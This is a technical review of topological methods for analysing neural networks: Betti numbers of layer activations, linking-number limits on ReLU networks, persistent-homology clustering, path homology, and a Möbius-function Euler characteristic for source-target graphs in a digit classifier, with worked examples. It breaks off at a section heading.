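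It may seem odd that two disks can merge when there is green between them. Naitzat and colleagues describe the transformation as folding. Suppose we fold the square like a sheet of paper, along a vertical line halfway between two disks. The disks land on each other, and if the pattern is symmetrical, green lands on green. In coordinates, the fold replaces x with |x|, which ReLU neurons can compute:

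|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Three neurons are enough to merge two pieces of a class into one. The first computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the third passes on y, shifted so that it is never negative. The next layer adds the first two outputs to get |x|, so disks centred at (−2, 1) and (2, 1) both end up centred at (2, 1). A trained network's folds are messier than this.

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, squashes every value to between −1 and 1 and never maps two different values to the same output, so it can't merge anything on its own. In the experiments, tanh networks did reduce the Betti numbers, but more slowly than ReLU networks, and sometimes the numbers rose between layers. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the merging to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Rounding can't be the only cause, because the weights can also merge pieces. A layer with fewer neurons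 than the one before it has to flatten the space, which can press two pieces together under any activation function.

The network's depth affected which layers simplified the topology. The first layers mostly changed distances between points without changing the topology, and in shallower networks the last few layers had to do nearly all the simplification. The loops of the interlocked rings took the most layers to remove.

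### How the scale changes the result on real digits

For MNIST, Naitzat and colleagues trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons each to tell 0s from all other digits. They first compressed each image from 784 numbers to 50. Nobody knows the true Betti numbers of handwritten 0s, so they couldn't calibrate the scale as before and instead reported results at three scales. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the 0s at some layers, where layer 0 is the input.

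| Network and scale | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 106 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| ReLU, 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 356 | 233 | 145 | 9 |
| tanh, 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| tanh, 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

They read this as an unmistakable reduction, and it is one at a scale of 1.5, which joins only direct neighbours. At 3.5, the 0s form a single piece without holes from the start, so the ReLU network has nothing to simplify. At 2.5, the ReLU count drops from 6 to 2 and then returns to 6, while the tanh count more than doubles on the way through the network. Raising the scale from 1.5 to 2.5 removes 519 of the 525 features at the input, so most of them probably come from the particular sample rather than the shape of handwritten 0s in general.

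The comparison between activation functions is more reliable. ReLU falls to 1 and stays there at every scale, while tanh never ends at 1.

### A measure of complexity that rises

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, repeated the nine-disk experiment and came to the opposite conclusion. They trained 100 networks with ten layers of 15 neurons and an output layer of two neurons. The topological complexity of the activations did not fall steadily from layer to layer. It also tended to increase during training, and better-trained networks departed further from a steady decline. Ten networks trained on MNIST showed the same pattern.

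Both groups use the term "topological complexity", but they calculate it differently. Naitzat and colleagues add up Betti numbers. Wheeler and colleagues use the whole persistence diagram and turn each interval into a tent-shaped function, which starts at the birth, peaks halfway at half the interval's length, and ends at the death. The collection of tents is called a persistence landscape, and its complexity is its overall size, which works out as

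complexity = √(sum of L³ / 12)

where L is the lifetime of each hole. Because of the cube, long-lived holes count for far more than short-lived ones. Nine loops with a lifetime of 0.1 give a sum of 0.009, while a single loop with a lifetime of 0.3 gives 0.027. A layer that closed eight of nine holes and widened the last one could therefore raise this measure, even though β₁ fell from 9 to 1.

Wheeler and colleagues also preprocess the data differently, using straight-line distances and rescaling each layer so that the two most distant vectors are 1 apart. If a layer pulls in a few outlying points, the rescaling enlarges everything else, including holes. Naitzat and colleagues count steps between neighbours, which is much less sensitive to this. Wheeler and colleagues also tracked the loops of the region around the disks, whereas the curves that Naitzat and colleagues show for these data give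 the number of pieces of the disks themselves.

On MNIST, the two groups measure quite different things. Wheeler and colleagues put all ten digits into one point cloud and used local homology, which here treats the half of the points farthest from the origin as a single point. They noticed that in the later layers each digit's activations seem to lie along a line running out from the origin. Gluing the outer ends of ten such lines together makes nine loops. So loops in the last layers are a sign that the digits have separated, and a good classifier ought to produce more of them.

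These differences could explain the entire conflict, but that is a guess, because neither paper applies both measures to the same networks. Both groups have released their code, so checking would not be hard. Either way, the claim that every layer simplifies the data looks doubtful, given the MNIST counts at a scale of 2.5. The results of Wheeler and colleagues don't contradict the weaker claim that each class ends up with fewer pieces and holes than it started with.

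### Why Betti numbers miss interlocked rings

Even a perfectly measured Betti number describes only the class itself, not where it lies relative to other classes. If two classes form interlocked rings, each ring has one piece and one loop, so the pair has β₀ = 2, β₁ = 2 and χ = 0. Each ring and the pair still have the same values after one ring is cut, pulled free of the other and rejoined. But the change matters for classification, because a flat boundary can separate the rings only once they are apart.

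Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, use an invariant that does register the difference. The linking number counts how many times one closed curve winds through another, with a sign for the direction. In their example, the first ring is a circle of radius 1 around the origin in the horizontal plane, and the second is the curve

(1 + cos s, 0, sin s)

The second ring crosses the horizontal plane twice, at (0, 0, 0), inside the first ring, and at (2, 0, 0), outside it. It passes through the first ring once, so the linking number is 1 or −1. When a plane separates two rings, each can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, so their linking number is 0. A network that classifies the rings perfectly must change the linking number to 0 before its final, linear step.

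Ren and Lim prove that a ReLU network with three neurons per layer can't do this, however many layers it has. They check each operation separately. If a layer's weight matrix is invertible, it only rotates, stretches, shears or reflects the space, so the linking number can at most change sign.

ReLU has the same result as gradually raising each negative coordinate to 0. The linking number is a whole number, so it could change only if the rings touched along the way. Any two points that touch would also end in the same place. A point from each class would then have identical activations, and the network could never tell them apart.

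That leaves weight matrices that aren't invertible, which flatten the space onto a plane or a line. Linked rings must cross when flattened, because their linking number can be computed from the signed crossings in a flat picture and would be 0 if there were none. So flattening also sends a point from each ring to the same place, and the network gives them the same output.

The same argument applies to every continuous activation function that never reverses direction, including tanh. It also applies in other dimensions, where the two-dimensional case is a point inside a circle. Adding one neuron per layer removes the obstacle. The five-disk network already had this extra neuron, since it used three per layer for two-dimensional data.

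Skip connections are another way out. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and this makes folding possible without any extra neurons:

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x)

For x = −2, the right-hand side is −2 + 4 = 2. A fold brings together points from opposite sides of the crease, which plain ReLU cannot do, by the sliding argument. A few folds are enough to unlink the rings. Activation functions that fall before they rise, such as GELU, can also fold, and attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, can too.

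### Testing the theorem

Ren and Lim trained networks with three neurons per layer on 6,000 points from two slightly thickened rings, with 30 runs for each design. The best plain ReLU network in the comparison with GELU reached 92.8% accuracy. In their best runs, GELU networks reached 100% at depths of 5 to 12 layers, and ReLU networks with skip connections reached 100% at every depth from three to eight. Best runs are the right comparison because the theorem is about what a network could possibly do, while averages also reflect how hard the network is to train. The ReLU average fell from 84.3% with three layers to 50.3% with 20, which is no better than guessing, and the theorem doesn't explain that decline.

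Networks with skip connections did much worse on a harder version of the task, with many linked pairs of spheres in five dimensions. With ten pairs, the best of 100 runs reached 85.4% with skip connections and 87.9% without them. GELU reached 91.1%. In theory, skip connections and GELU can perform the same folds, so the difference probably comes from what the networks learn in training.

They also looked for links in CIFAR-10. They projected every image onto the three directions in which the images vary most, then searched for interlocked loops of neighbouring images from two classes. They repeated the search 11 times for each of the 45 pairs of classes and found links in more than 70% of runs for 27 pairs.

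The search found a link between deer and dogs in 10 of the 11 runs. On this pair, the best convolutional network with an activation function that can fold scored 90.8%, against 89.6% for the best one without. On frogs and ships, which the search linked in only two runs, the scores were 97.9% and 97.8%. The advantage on deer and dogs disappeared with skip connections, as the theory predicts. Across all pairs, more consistently linked classes were easier to confuse, with a correlation of about 0.48.

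This is suggestive, but there is a big gap between the theorem and the photographs. Two loops can be linked only in three dimensions. In general, shapes of dimensions m and n link in a space of dimension m + n + 1, so any two loops can be separated in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The loops that the search found are linked only in the three-dimensional projection, and the networks don't work in that projection. Ren and Lim acknowledge this and call the evidence correlational.

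Another explanation is that deer and dogs look alike, so their points probably overlap in the projection, which would produce both tangled loops and classification errors. The frog and ship networks were already right about 98% of the time, which left little room for any advantage. In a closer look at birds and deer, the advantage grew to 6.5 percentage points for the images nearest to a detected link, but that is a difference of only about two images out of 31.

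### How class clusters form

Most studies of larger networks ignore loops and links and examine which images make up each piece. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) studies a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, that scored 96.0% on CIFAR-10. For 200 test images, 20 from each class, it tracks how the pieces merge at each layer as the distance threshold rises. The distance between two activation vectors depends only on the angle between them.

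Counting pieces in this way is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly joins the two closest groups. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge this but argue that persistent homology still helps because it gives every piece a lifetime. They argue that their main contribution is a set of linked diagrams for exploring the result.

Their most useful number is homogeneity. For each class, they find the piece with the most images of that class. Homogeneity is the fraction of all images that these pieces contain. It stayed near 0.05, the lowest possible value, through the early and middle layers, where almost every image was in a piece of its own. It jumped to 0.77 in the second-to-last layer and 0.87 in the last, where the 200 images formed about 33 pieces.

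Part of this jump may come from how they choose the threshold. At each layer they pick the one that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity, where purity is again the share in the most common class. Two hundred images in separate clusters have perfect purity and a homogeneity of 0.05, so they score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. A clustering with a purity of 0.6 and a homogeneity of 0.9 would score only 0.69. A middle layer with rough but real class clusters could therefore look as if it had none.

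Athreya and Rosen also stored the network's weights as 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory. Accuracy fell by two points, to 94.0%, while homogeneity in the second-to-last layer fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They interpret the drop in homogeneity as damage that accuracy doesn't reveal. But their first analysis gives 0.77 for the same layer of the same uncompressed network, so a drop of 0.10 isn't much larger than the 0.06 difference between their own measurements.

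Their one language experiment used a version of BERT, a transformer that processes text but doesn't generate it, trained to label names of people, organisations and places. They compared up to 75 tokens (words or parts of words) per layer. In the last layer, tokens of the same type formed visible clusters. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the sample is tiny and this model was trained to separate exactly these types.

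Other researchers had already applied a different topological method, Mapper, to BERT. Mapper divides a point cloud into overlapping regions, clusters the points in each region, and draws a graph with one node per cluster and an edge wherever two clusters share points. *TopoAct* (2019) used it to explore individual layers of BERT and of two image classifiers, and *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) used it to show how an image classifier arranges its classes in a hierarchy at each layer. The graphs are good for browsing but harder to use as measurements, because they depend on the choice of regions.

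### Following the same loop through the network

Even if two layers each have two loops, the loops in one may not be the same as the loops in the other. In *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025) matches the pieces and loops of one layer with those of the next by following each input's path through the network.

The first test uses two concentric circles, one per class, and a sigmoid network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The input and the hidden layer each have two prominent loops, but the matching suggests that only one of the input's loops persists in the hidden layer, while the other disappears and a new one forms.

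This is probably an artefact. A sigmoid layer from two neurons to three can't tear or merge anything unless its weights collapse the plane to a line or a point, so both circles should survive. The choice of scale seems a more likely cause. Paluzo-Hidalgo uses a scale of 0.5 for the input, but one of the two loops there lasts only until 0.45.

In the second test, an MLP with four hidden layers sorts recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and concerning. The topology changed only within the first three layers, so Paluzo-Hidalgo concluded that the network was larger than necessary and trained another with a single hidden layer, which reached 96% accuracy. The paper doesn't report the larger network's accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the smaller one was less accurate.

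In the small network, most of the input's pieces had merged into three by the hidden layer, and the two largest each consisted almost entirely of one class. The method makes this result more likely because it joins two inputs at an early layer only if they end up in the same group at the output. A class that the network eventually separates will therefore look separate from the beginning.

Paluzo-Hidalgo also proves that if a flat boundary separates two classes, one can build a complex in which the classes form disconnected pieces. The converse is false, because two interlocked rings are disconnected but no flat boundary separates them.

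## Counting alternative routes from an input neuron to an output neuron

A graph of neurons, unlike a point cloud, shows the routes a signal takes from a pixel to an output. A suitably defined Euler characteristic can detect alternative routes, though the ordinary version can't.

### An MLP has no triangles

The usual way to turn a directed graph into a complex is to fill in its cliques, the groups of points in which an arc joins every pair. Three neurons form a triangle only if arcs run from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the first to the third. In an MLP, that last arc would have to skip a layer, so it doesn't exist. Chowdhury, Gebhart and colleagues (2019), in *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks*, conclude that the complex is just the graph itself. It has one piece, and the number of loops is

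β₁ = 1 − neurons + connections

The Euler characteristic is therefore neurons minus connections. For the digit classifier with layers of 784, 128, 128, 128 and 10 neurons, that is

χ = 1,178 − 134,400 = −133,222

This is the same before and after training, and for every image.

One way to get triangles is to link neurons that aren't in neighbouring layers. In *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, Watanabe and Yamana (2021) scale the positive weights coming into each neuron so that they add up to 1, then multiply these values along a path. If u supplies 0.5 of v's positive weight and v supplies 0.4 of w's, then u has a relevance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to w. When several paths join two neurons, they use the largest product. At any threshold up to 0.2, u, v and w form a filled triangle. Watanabe and Yamana report that the resulting loops reflect the difficulty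 of the task and whether the network has more neurons than it needs. But the calculation uses only weights, so it gives one result per network and can't be used to compare classes.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) builds larger simplices by lowering the activations of a group of neurons together and checking whether another neuron responds. Small trained networks produced complexes with up to 365 simplices, compared with at most 23 for hand-built networks that do the same task. However, randomly initialised networks produced complexes of comparable size, so a large complex isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

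### Path homology and its cost

Path homology replaces cliques with paths. Its building blocks are sequences of neurons that follow the arcs, such as a → b → c. To find the boundary of a sequence, we remove one neuron at a time, with alternating signs:

boundary of abc = bc − ac + ab

The term ac is a problem because no arc runs from a to c. Suppose, however, that there is a second route from a to c, through b′. The boundary of the difference abc − ab′c is

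bc + ab − b′c − ab′

The two ac terms cancel, and every remaining term is an arc. Path homology includes only combinations like this one, whose boundaries follow the arcs. Two alternative routes between the same neurons can therefore fill in the loop they form, even without triangles.

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the path homology of a fully connected MLP. It has holes only in the highest possible dimension, and their number is the product of (width − 1) over all the layers. For the digit classifier, this gives

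783 × 127 × 127 × 127 × 9 ≈ 14.4 billion

This number also depends only on the layer widths. The weights begin to matter when weak connections are removed. Chowdhury and colleagues tried this on a network with layers of 4, 10 and 3 neurons, which they trained ten times on a dataset of iris flower measurements, starting from different random weights. The full network has 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 two-dimensional holes. As they removed connections from weakest to strongest, this number fell gradually, while the number of one-dimensional holes rose and then fell. Both patterns surprised them, but the experiment doesn't connect either one to what the network had learned.

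Path homology also takes a lot of computation. *Recursive Computation of Path Homology for Stratified Digraphs* (Zhu and Chi, 2024) reports that the work for the general algorithm grows as n⁶⁺³ᵖ for n neurons and holes of dimension p. The holes of the full digit classifier have dimension 4, so the exponent is 18, and doubling the number of neurons could multiply the work by 262,144. Zhu and Chi found a faster method for the highest dimension, which computes the holes of a network from those of the same network without its last layer and doesn't need to keep track of individual paths. They compared it with the general algorithm on random networks with a depth of up to 10 and up to ten neurons per layer, far fewer than 128.

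Even with a fast algorithm, path homology would describe the network as a whole, so it wouldn't isolate the routes from a particular pixel to the output for 4.

### From reachability to a complex

Huntsman makes this separation using source-target graphs. Each graph has a single input neuron, s, a single output neuron, t, and some of the hidden neurons and arcs on routes between them, chosen using weights and activations.

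A neuron is reachable from another if a directed path leads to it from that neuron. A chain is a sequence of neurons, each reachable from the one before. The order complex has a point for every hidden neuron and a simplex for every chain of hidden neurons. If arcs run from a to b and from b to c, then a, b and c form a chain, so they make a filled triangle even if no arc joins a and c. Dropping a neuron from a chain leaves a shorter chain, so every face of a simplex is also in the complex.

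The order complex leaves out s and t because including either one would make its Euler characteristic 1 for every source-target graph. Every hidden neuron is reachable from s, so s could join any chain. The complex would then be a cone with s at its tip, and a cone can always shrink to a point. Wachs explains this for ordered sets in general in *Poset Topology*. The same thing happens with reachability homology, which Hepworth and Roff define in *The reachability homology of a directed graph* (2023) using all the chains in a graph, including those that contain s and t.

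Without s and t, the shape of the order complex depends on the routes. Suppose a network with three hidden layers has three routes that share no hidden neurons and have no arcs between them. Each route gives a filled triangle, so the order complex has three pieces and χ = 3. The reduced Euler characteristic is χ − 1, which is 2 here. It is 0 for a single route and −1 when s connects directly to t with no hidden neurons.

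### The Möbius function

Listing every chain can take a long time. With all its connections, the digit classifier has 128³ triangles in the order complex for each pixel and digit, or about 2.1 million. The Möbius function gives the same answer with one number per neuron, 386 in total. It starts with μ(s) = 1. The value of any other neuron v is

μ(v) = −(sum of μ(u) over every neuron u that can reach v)

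where the sum includes s. The value at t is the reduced Euler characteristic of the order complex. This result is known as the Philip Hall theorem.

The theorem is easier to understand if we think of μ(v) as a count of the chains from s to v, where a chain counts as +1 if it has an even number of steps and −1 if it has an odd number. Every chain to v takes its last step from some neuron u, and removing that step leaves a chain to u with the opposite sign. The count for v is therefore minus the sum of the counts for all the neurons that can reach v, which is the rule above.

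*On the Categorification of the Möbius Function* (2014) uses this count to link the Möbius function to the Euler characteristic. The chain that goes straight from s to t has one step and contributes −1. A chain with one hidden neuron in between has two steps and contributes +1, a chain with two hidden neurons contributes −1, and so on. The total is

−1 + points − edges + triangles − …

which is the reduced Euler characteristic.

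### Adding distance

The order complex records whether one neuron can reach another, but not how far apart they are. Magnitude homology uses distance as well. It grew out of magnitude, a measure of size that the mathematician Tom Leinster introduced for sets of points with distances between them. In Willerton (2018), in *Magnitude Homology Reading Seminar, I*, magnitude appears as an "effective number of points". Two points at distance d have magnitude

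2 / (1 + q), where q = e⁻ᵈ

When the points are very close, q is almost 1 and so is the magnitude. When they are far apart, q is almost 0 and the magnitude is almost 2.

For a graph, the distance between two points is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. With two points x and y joined by one edge, the magnitude expands as

2 / (1 + q) = 2 − 2q + 2q² − 2q³ + …

The coefficients count sequences of points, with a sign that alternates with the number of steps. Two sequences have length 0 (x and y), two have length 1 (xy and yx), two have length 2 (xyx and yxy), and so on. The length of a sequence is the sum of the distances between successive points. *Categorifying the magnitude of a graph* (Hepworth and Willerton, 2015) builds a homology theory from these sequences. To find the boundary of a sequence, we remove its interior points one at a time and keep each result only if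 the length stays the same, which requires the removed point to lie on a shortest path between its two neighbours. The paper proves that the Euler characteristic of the sequences of length n is the coefficient of qⁿ.

The Euler characteristic loses some of the detail here too. In a comment on Willerton's post, Yuzhou Gu pointed out that two 16-point graphs, the 4-by-4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, have the same magnitude but different magnitude homology. At length 4, the rook's graph has 6,480 independent holes, all in the same dimension. The Shrikhande graph has 6,624 in that dimension and 144 in the one below. The Euler characteristic subtracts the 144 from the 6,624, so at this length it is 6,480 for both graphs.

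*Bigraded path homology and the magnitude-path spectral sequence* (Hepworth and Roff, 2024) describes the version of magnitude homology for directed graphs, which measures distance along the arcs and uses only sequences in which each point can be reached from the one before. Yasuhiko Asao showed that path homology comes from a later stage of the same calculation, where less information remains. For example, magnitude homology always determines the number of arcs, but graphs with different numbers of arcs can have the same path homology.

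The boundary never removes the first or last point, so we can treat the sequences from s to t separately. From here on, χ means the Euler characteristic of these sequences, called the source-target Euler characteristic. In a graph without cycles, a sequence can never return to a point it has left, so there are only finitely many sequences to count.

An MLP is a layered graph, in which every arc leads to the next layer. The distance from a neuron to any neuron it can reach is the difference between their layer numbers. Every sequence from s to t therefore has the same total length, which is 4 when there are three hidden layers, and removing a hidden neuron from a sequence never changes that length. The length condition therefore has no effect, and the sequences are the chains of the order complex with s and t added at the ends. Huntsman uses this to prove that the source-target Euler characteristic,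 the reduced Euler characteristic of the order complex, and μ(t) are equal in a layered graph.

Magnitude homology isn't strictly needed for an ordinary MLP, because the Möbius function gives the same number. Mathematicians have used the Möbius function to study ordered sets since Gian-Carlo Rota's work in 1964. Magnitude homology becomes useful when some connections skip layers.

### Full connection and bottlenecks

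Suppose the three hidden layers have n₁, n₂ and n₃ neurons, s connects to every neuron in the first, neighbouring hidden layers are fully connected, and every neuron in the last connects to t. Then computing the Möbius function takes only a few lines.

- Only s can reach a neuron in the first hidden layer, so each has the value −1.
- The values so far add up to 1 − n₁, so each neuron in the second layer has the value n₁ − 1.
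- The total is now (1 − n₁) + n₂(n₁ − 1) = (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1), so each neuron in the third layer has the value −(n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1).

Adding the third layer and reversing the sign gives the value at t:

χ = (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)(n₃ − 1)

For the digit classifier, this number is 127³ = 2,048,383 for each of the 7,840 pairs of a pixel and a digit. It, too, is the same for every network with these hidden layers, so any information about digits must come from the choice of which neurons and arcs to keep.

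Each additional layer multiplies the result by its width minus one and reverses the sign. Layers of two neurons show why the sign reverses. One layer is two separate points. Two fully connected layers form a square, which has a loop. With a third layer, the order complex is the surface of an octahedron (6 points, 12 edges and 8 triangles), which encloses a hollow. Pieces and hollows raise χ, but loops lower it, so the reduced Euler characteristics are 1, −1 and 1.

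Comparing networks of different depths is therefore risky. If every hidden layer has three neurons, three separate routes give χ = 2 at any depth, while fully connecting the layers gives 8 with three hidden layers and −16 with four. Adding routes can thus raise χ in one network and lower it in another. Full connection gives a positive value in both of Huntsman's digit classifiers, which have three and five hidden layers.

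The product is zero if any hidden layer has just one neuron. More generally, Huntsman proves that if every route from s to t passes through the same hidden neuron, v, then the magnitude homology from s to t is zero at every length, and so is χ. We can see this for χ by pairing each chain that doesn't contain v with the same chain with v inserted, which is always possible because v can reach, or be reached from, every other neuron. The two chains in each pair differ by one step, so they have opposite signs and cancel.

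So χ isn't the number of routes. Fully connected hidden layers of 9, 1 and 3 neurons have 27 routes, as do layers of 3, 3 and 3, but χ is 0 for the first network and 8 for the second. Every route in the first network passes through the single neuron in its middle layer, and a bottleneck like this makes χ zero however many routes lead into and out of it.

### Three hidden layers

With three hidden layers, no chain contains more than three hidden neurons, so we can write out the whole count. Let

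- V be the number of hidden neurons,
- A the number of arcs between hidden layers,
- R the number of pairs in which a neuron in the first hidden layer can reach one in the third, and
- P the number of two-step routes from the first hidden layer to the third.

The order complex has V points. Its edges are the A arcs and the R reachable pairs, and its triangles are the P routes. Therefore

χ = −1 + V − A − R + P

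The arcs that leave s or enter t don't appear, because s and t aren't in the order complex. The formula assumes that every hidden neuron lies on some route from s to t.

The last two terms are easier to interpret together. If two neurons have r routes between them, they add r to P and 1 to R, which leaves r − 1. This is the number of extra routes, beyond the one needed to connect the pair. The formula becomes

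χ = (V − A − 1) + extra routes

When V and A are fixed, χ rises by one for each extra route between a pair that is already connected. A route that connects a new pair adds one to both P and R, so χ doesn't change. In the fully connected 3-3-3 network, V − A − 1 = 9 − 18 − 1 = −10. Each of the nine pairs has three routes, two of them extra, which makes 18 extra routes, so χ = −10 + 18 = 8, as before.

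A network needs at least three hidden layers for χ to depend on anything but size. With one hidden layer, the order complex is a set of separate points and χ = V − 1. With two, it is a graph without triangles and χ = V − A − 1, which has the same problem as the neurons-minus-edges count at the start.

Huntsman illustrates the effect with randomly sampled graphs that have three hidden layers of six neurons each, with ten arcs between each pair of neighbouring layers. For all of these graphs, V − A − 1 = 18 − 20 − 1 = −3, so any difference in χ comes from extra routes. In his examples, χ rises as the graphs become more parallel, as the formula implies.

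### Two graphs of the same size

A smaller example is easy to check by hand. Three hidden layers, a, b and c, have three neurons each. The source connects to all of layer a, and all of layer c connects to the target. The arcs between hidden layers include

a1b1, a2b2, a3b3, a1b2 and b1c1, b2c2, b3c3

One more arc completes the graph. We can add either b1c2 or b3c1.

With b1c2, the routes are a1b1c1, a1b1c2, a1b2c2, a2b2c2 and a3b3c3. Two of them run from a1 to c2, so five routes connect only four pairs:

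χ = −1 + 9 − 8 − 4 + 5 = 1

With b3c1, the routes are a1b1c1, a1b2c2, a2b2c2, a3b3c3 and a3b3c1. These five routes connect five different pairs:

χ = −1 + 9 − 8 − 5 + 5 = 0

The Möbius function gives the same results.

| Neuron | μ with b1c2 | μ with b3c1 |
|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 1 |
| a1, a2, a3 | −1 each | −1 each |
| b1 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 | 1 | 1 |
| b3 | 0 | 0 |
| c1 | 0 | 1 |
| c2 | 0 | 0 |
| c3 | 0 | 0 |
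| t | 1 | 0 |

c1 is the only hidden neuron whose value differs between the two graphs. In the first graph, s, a1 and b1 can reach it, and their values add up to 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In the second, a3 and b3 can reach it too, so the sum is −1 and c1's value is 1. The values of all the neurons other than t add up to −1 in the first graph and 0 in the second.

Both graphs have nine hidden neurons, four arcs between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers, and five routes. Their degree counts also agree. In the middle layer, for example, each graph has one neuron with one arc in and two out, one with two in and one out, and one with one in and one out. The difference in χ must therefore come from how the arcs are arranged.

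Counting the connected pieces of the hidden layers, ignoring direction, is much simpler and would distinguish these two graphs just as well. In the first graph, a3, b3 and c3 form a separate piece, so the order complex has two pieces. In the second, the arc b3c1 attaches them to the rest, so the complex has one piece. Neither complex has any unfilled loops.

To see what direction adds, consider two graphs with two neurons in each hidden layer:

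| | Arcs from a to b | Arcs from b to c | R | P | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First graph | a1b1, a1b2, a2b1, a2b2 | b1c1, b2c2 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Second graph | a1b1, a1b2, a2b2 | b1c1, b1c2, b2c2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

If we ignore the layers and the directions of the arcs, the hidden parts of these graphs are identical. Each is a loop of four neurons with one more neuron attached at each of two opposite corners. Any measurement of the undirected, unweighted graph therefore gives the same result for both. In the first graph, the loop goes back and forth between layers a and b, and nothing fills it. In the second, the loop consists of two routes from a1 to c2, so two triangles fill it. This pair is less closely matched than the previous one because the graphs have the same total number of arcs but distribute them differently between the layers.

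The nine-neuron examples also show that χ = 0 doesn't imply a bottleneck. The graph with b3c1 has χ = 0, but its routes a1b1c1 and a2b2c2 share no hidden neuron.

### Skip connections and path lengths

In a network with skip connections, routes from s to t can have different lengths, and magnitude homology gives a separate Euler characteristic for each length. The smallest example has two hidden neurons, x and y, in a single layer. Without a skip connection, the sequences from s to t are st, sxt and syt, all of length 2. The first contributes −1 and the other two contribute +1 each, so χ = 1.

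Now add an arc straight from s to t. The distance from s to t falls to 1, so the sequence st has length 1, while the other two still have length 2. Removing x from sxt now shortens it, so st is no longer part of its boundary. The sequences of each length form separate calculations, which give

χ = −1 at length 1, and χ = 2 at length 2

The Möbius function can find both values at once if we multiply each term by q raised to the distance. The values of x and y are then −q each, and the value at t is

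−(q − q² − q²) = −q + 2q²

The coefficients are the two Euler characteristics. Setting q = 1 adds them and gives 1, the same as without the skip connection. The skip connection doesn't change which neurons can reach which, so the order complex stays the same. The connection can be detected only from the separate values for each length.

Huntsman's digit classifiers have no skip connections, so each source-target graph has a single χ. In a network with many skip connections, each pair of input and output neurons would have a list of χ values, and comparing two classes would require a way to compare these lists.

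## Measuring a digit classifier with graphs of fixed size

If every connection is kept, the digit classifier with three hidden layers has χ = 2,048,383 for every pixel and every digit. To make χ vary, Huntsman keeps only part of the network, and in his July 2026 experiment the images determine which part. Every graph from a given network has the same number of neurons and arcs, so differences in χ must come from how the arcs are arranged. However, the selection rule uses the brightness of the pixel, so the outline of a digit could appear in the results even if the network had learned nothing.

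### Scoring neurons and arcs

Each graph starts with a pixel s, an output neuron t and one true class. Huntsman takes the images of that class that the network assigned to t's digit, which make up one cell of the confusion matrix. If the cell contains N images, the score of a hidden neuron u is

ν(u) = (1/N) × Σ |s(x)| · [u fires on x]

The sum runs over the images x in the cell, and s(x) is the pixel's value in image x. The bracket is 1 if u has a nonzero activation on x and 0 otherwise. So we add up the pixel's brightness in the images that activate u, then divide by the number of images in the cell. A neuron scores highly if it tends to be active when the pixel is lit.

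The score of an arc from u to v, with weight w, is

score(u → v) = |w| × (1/N) × Σ |s(x)| · [u fires on x] · [v fires on x]

This is the size of the weight multiplied by the pixel's average brightness, counting only the images that activate both neurons.

Suppose a cell has three images, u and v are in one hidden layer, and y is in the next.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Neuron score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
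| Pixel brightness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| u | fires | fires | silent | 0.5 |
| v | fires | silent | fires | 0.3 |
| y | silent | fires | fires | 0.2 |

If the arc from u to y has weight −1.5, its score is 1.5 × 0.6/3 = 0.3, because u and y fire together only on image 2. The arc from v to y scores 0 even if its weight is 4, because v and y fire together only on image 3, where the pixel is dark.

These scores ignore how strongly a neuron fires. An activation of 0.01 counts as much as an activation of 10. In Gebhart and Schrater's graphs, by contrast, an edge's strength is proportional to the activation.

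### Filling the graph to a fixed size

Huntsman keeps the k highest-scoring neurons in each hidden layer. Between each pair of adjacent hidden layers, he adds the best outgoing arc of every neuron on the left and the best incoming arc of every neuron on the right. This puts every neuron on a route from s to t, as a source-target graph requires. It produces at most 2k arcs, and usually fewer, because one arc can be the best one for the neurons at both ends. He then adds the highest-scoring remaining arcs until each pair of layers has exactly 2k.

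The edges at the two ends of the graph are determined. Neurons in the first hidden layer can be reached only from s, so s must connect to all k of them, and all k neurons in the last hidden layer must connect to t.

The experiment uses k = 64, half of each layer. With three hidden layers, each graph has 192 hidden neurons and 128 arcs in each of the two gaps, out of 4,096 possible. The formula from the previous section becomes

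χ = 192 − 256 − 1 + extra routes = −65 + extra routes

where an extra route joins two neurons that another route already joins. The fixed counts leave a lot of room for χ to vary, as three arrangements of the same size show.

| Arrangement of the arcs | Extra routes | χ |
|---|---|---|
| No pair has more than one route | 0 | −65 |
| 32 separate blocks, each with two neurons per layer, fully connected | 128 | 63 |
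| One fully connected block with eight neurons per layer, 56 separate routes, and eight spare arcs per gap | at least 448 | at least 383 |

A high χ therefore suggests that the best arcs concentrate on small groups of neurons, while a low χ suggests that they are spread out. With five hidden layers, each graph has 320 hidden neurons and 512 arcs between them. Longer chains in these graphs add more terms with alternating signs to χ, so a high value no longer has this simple interpretation.

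### Two ways to compute χ

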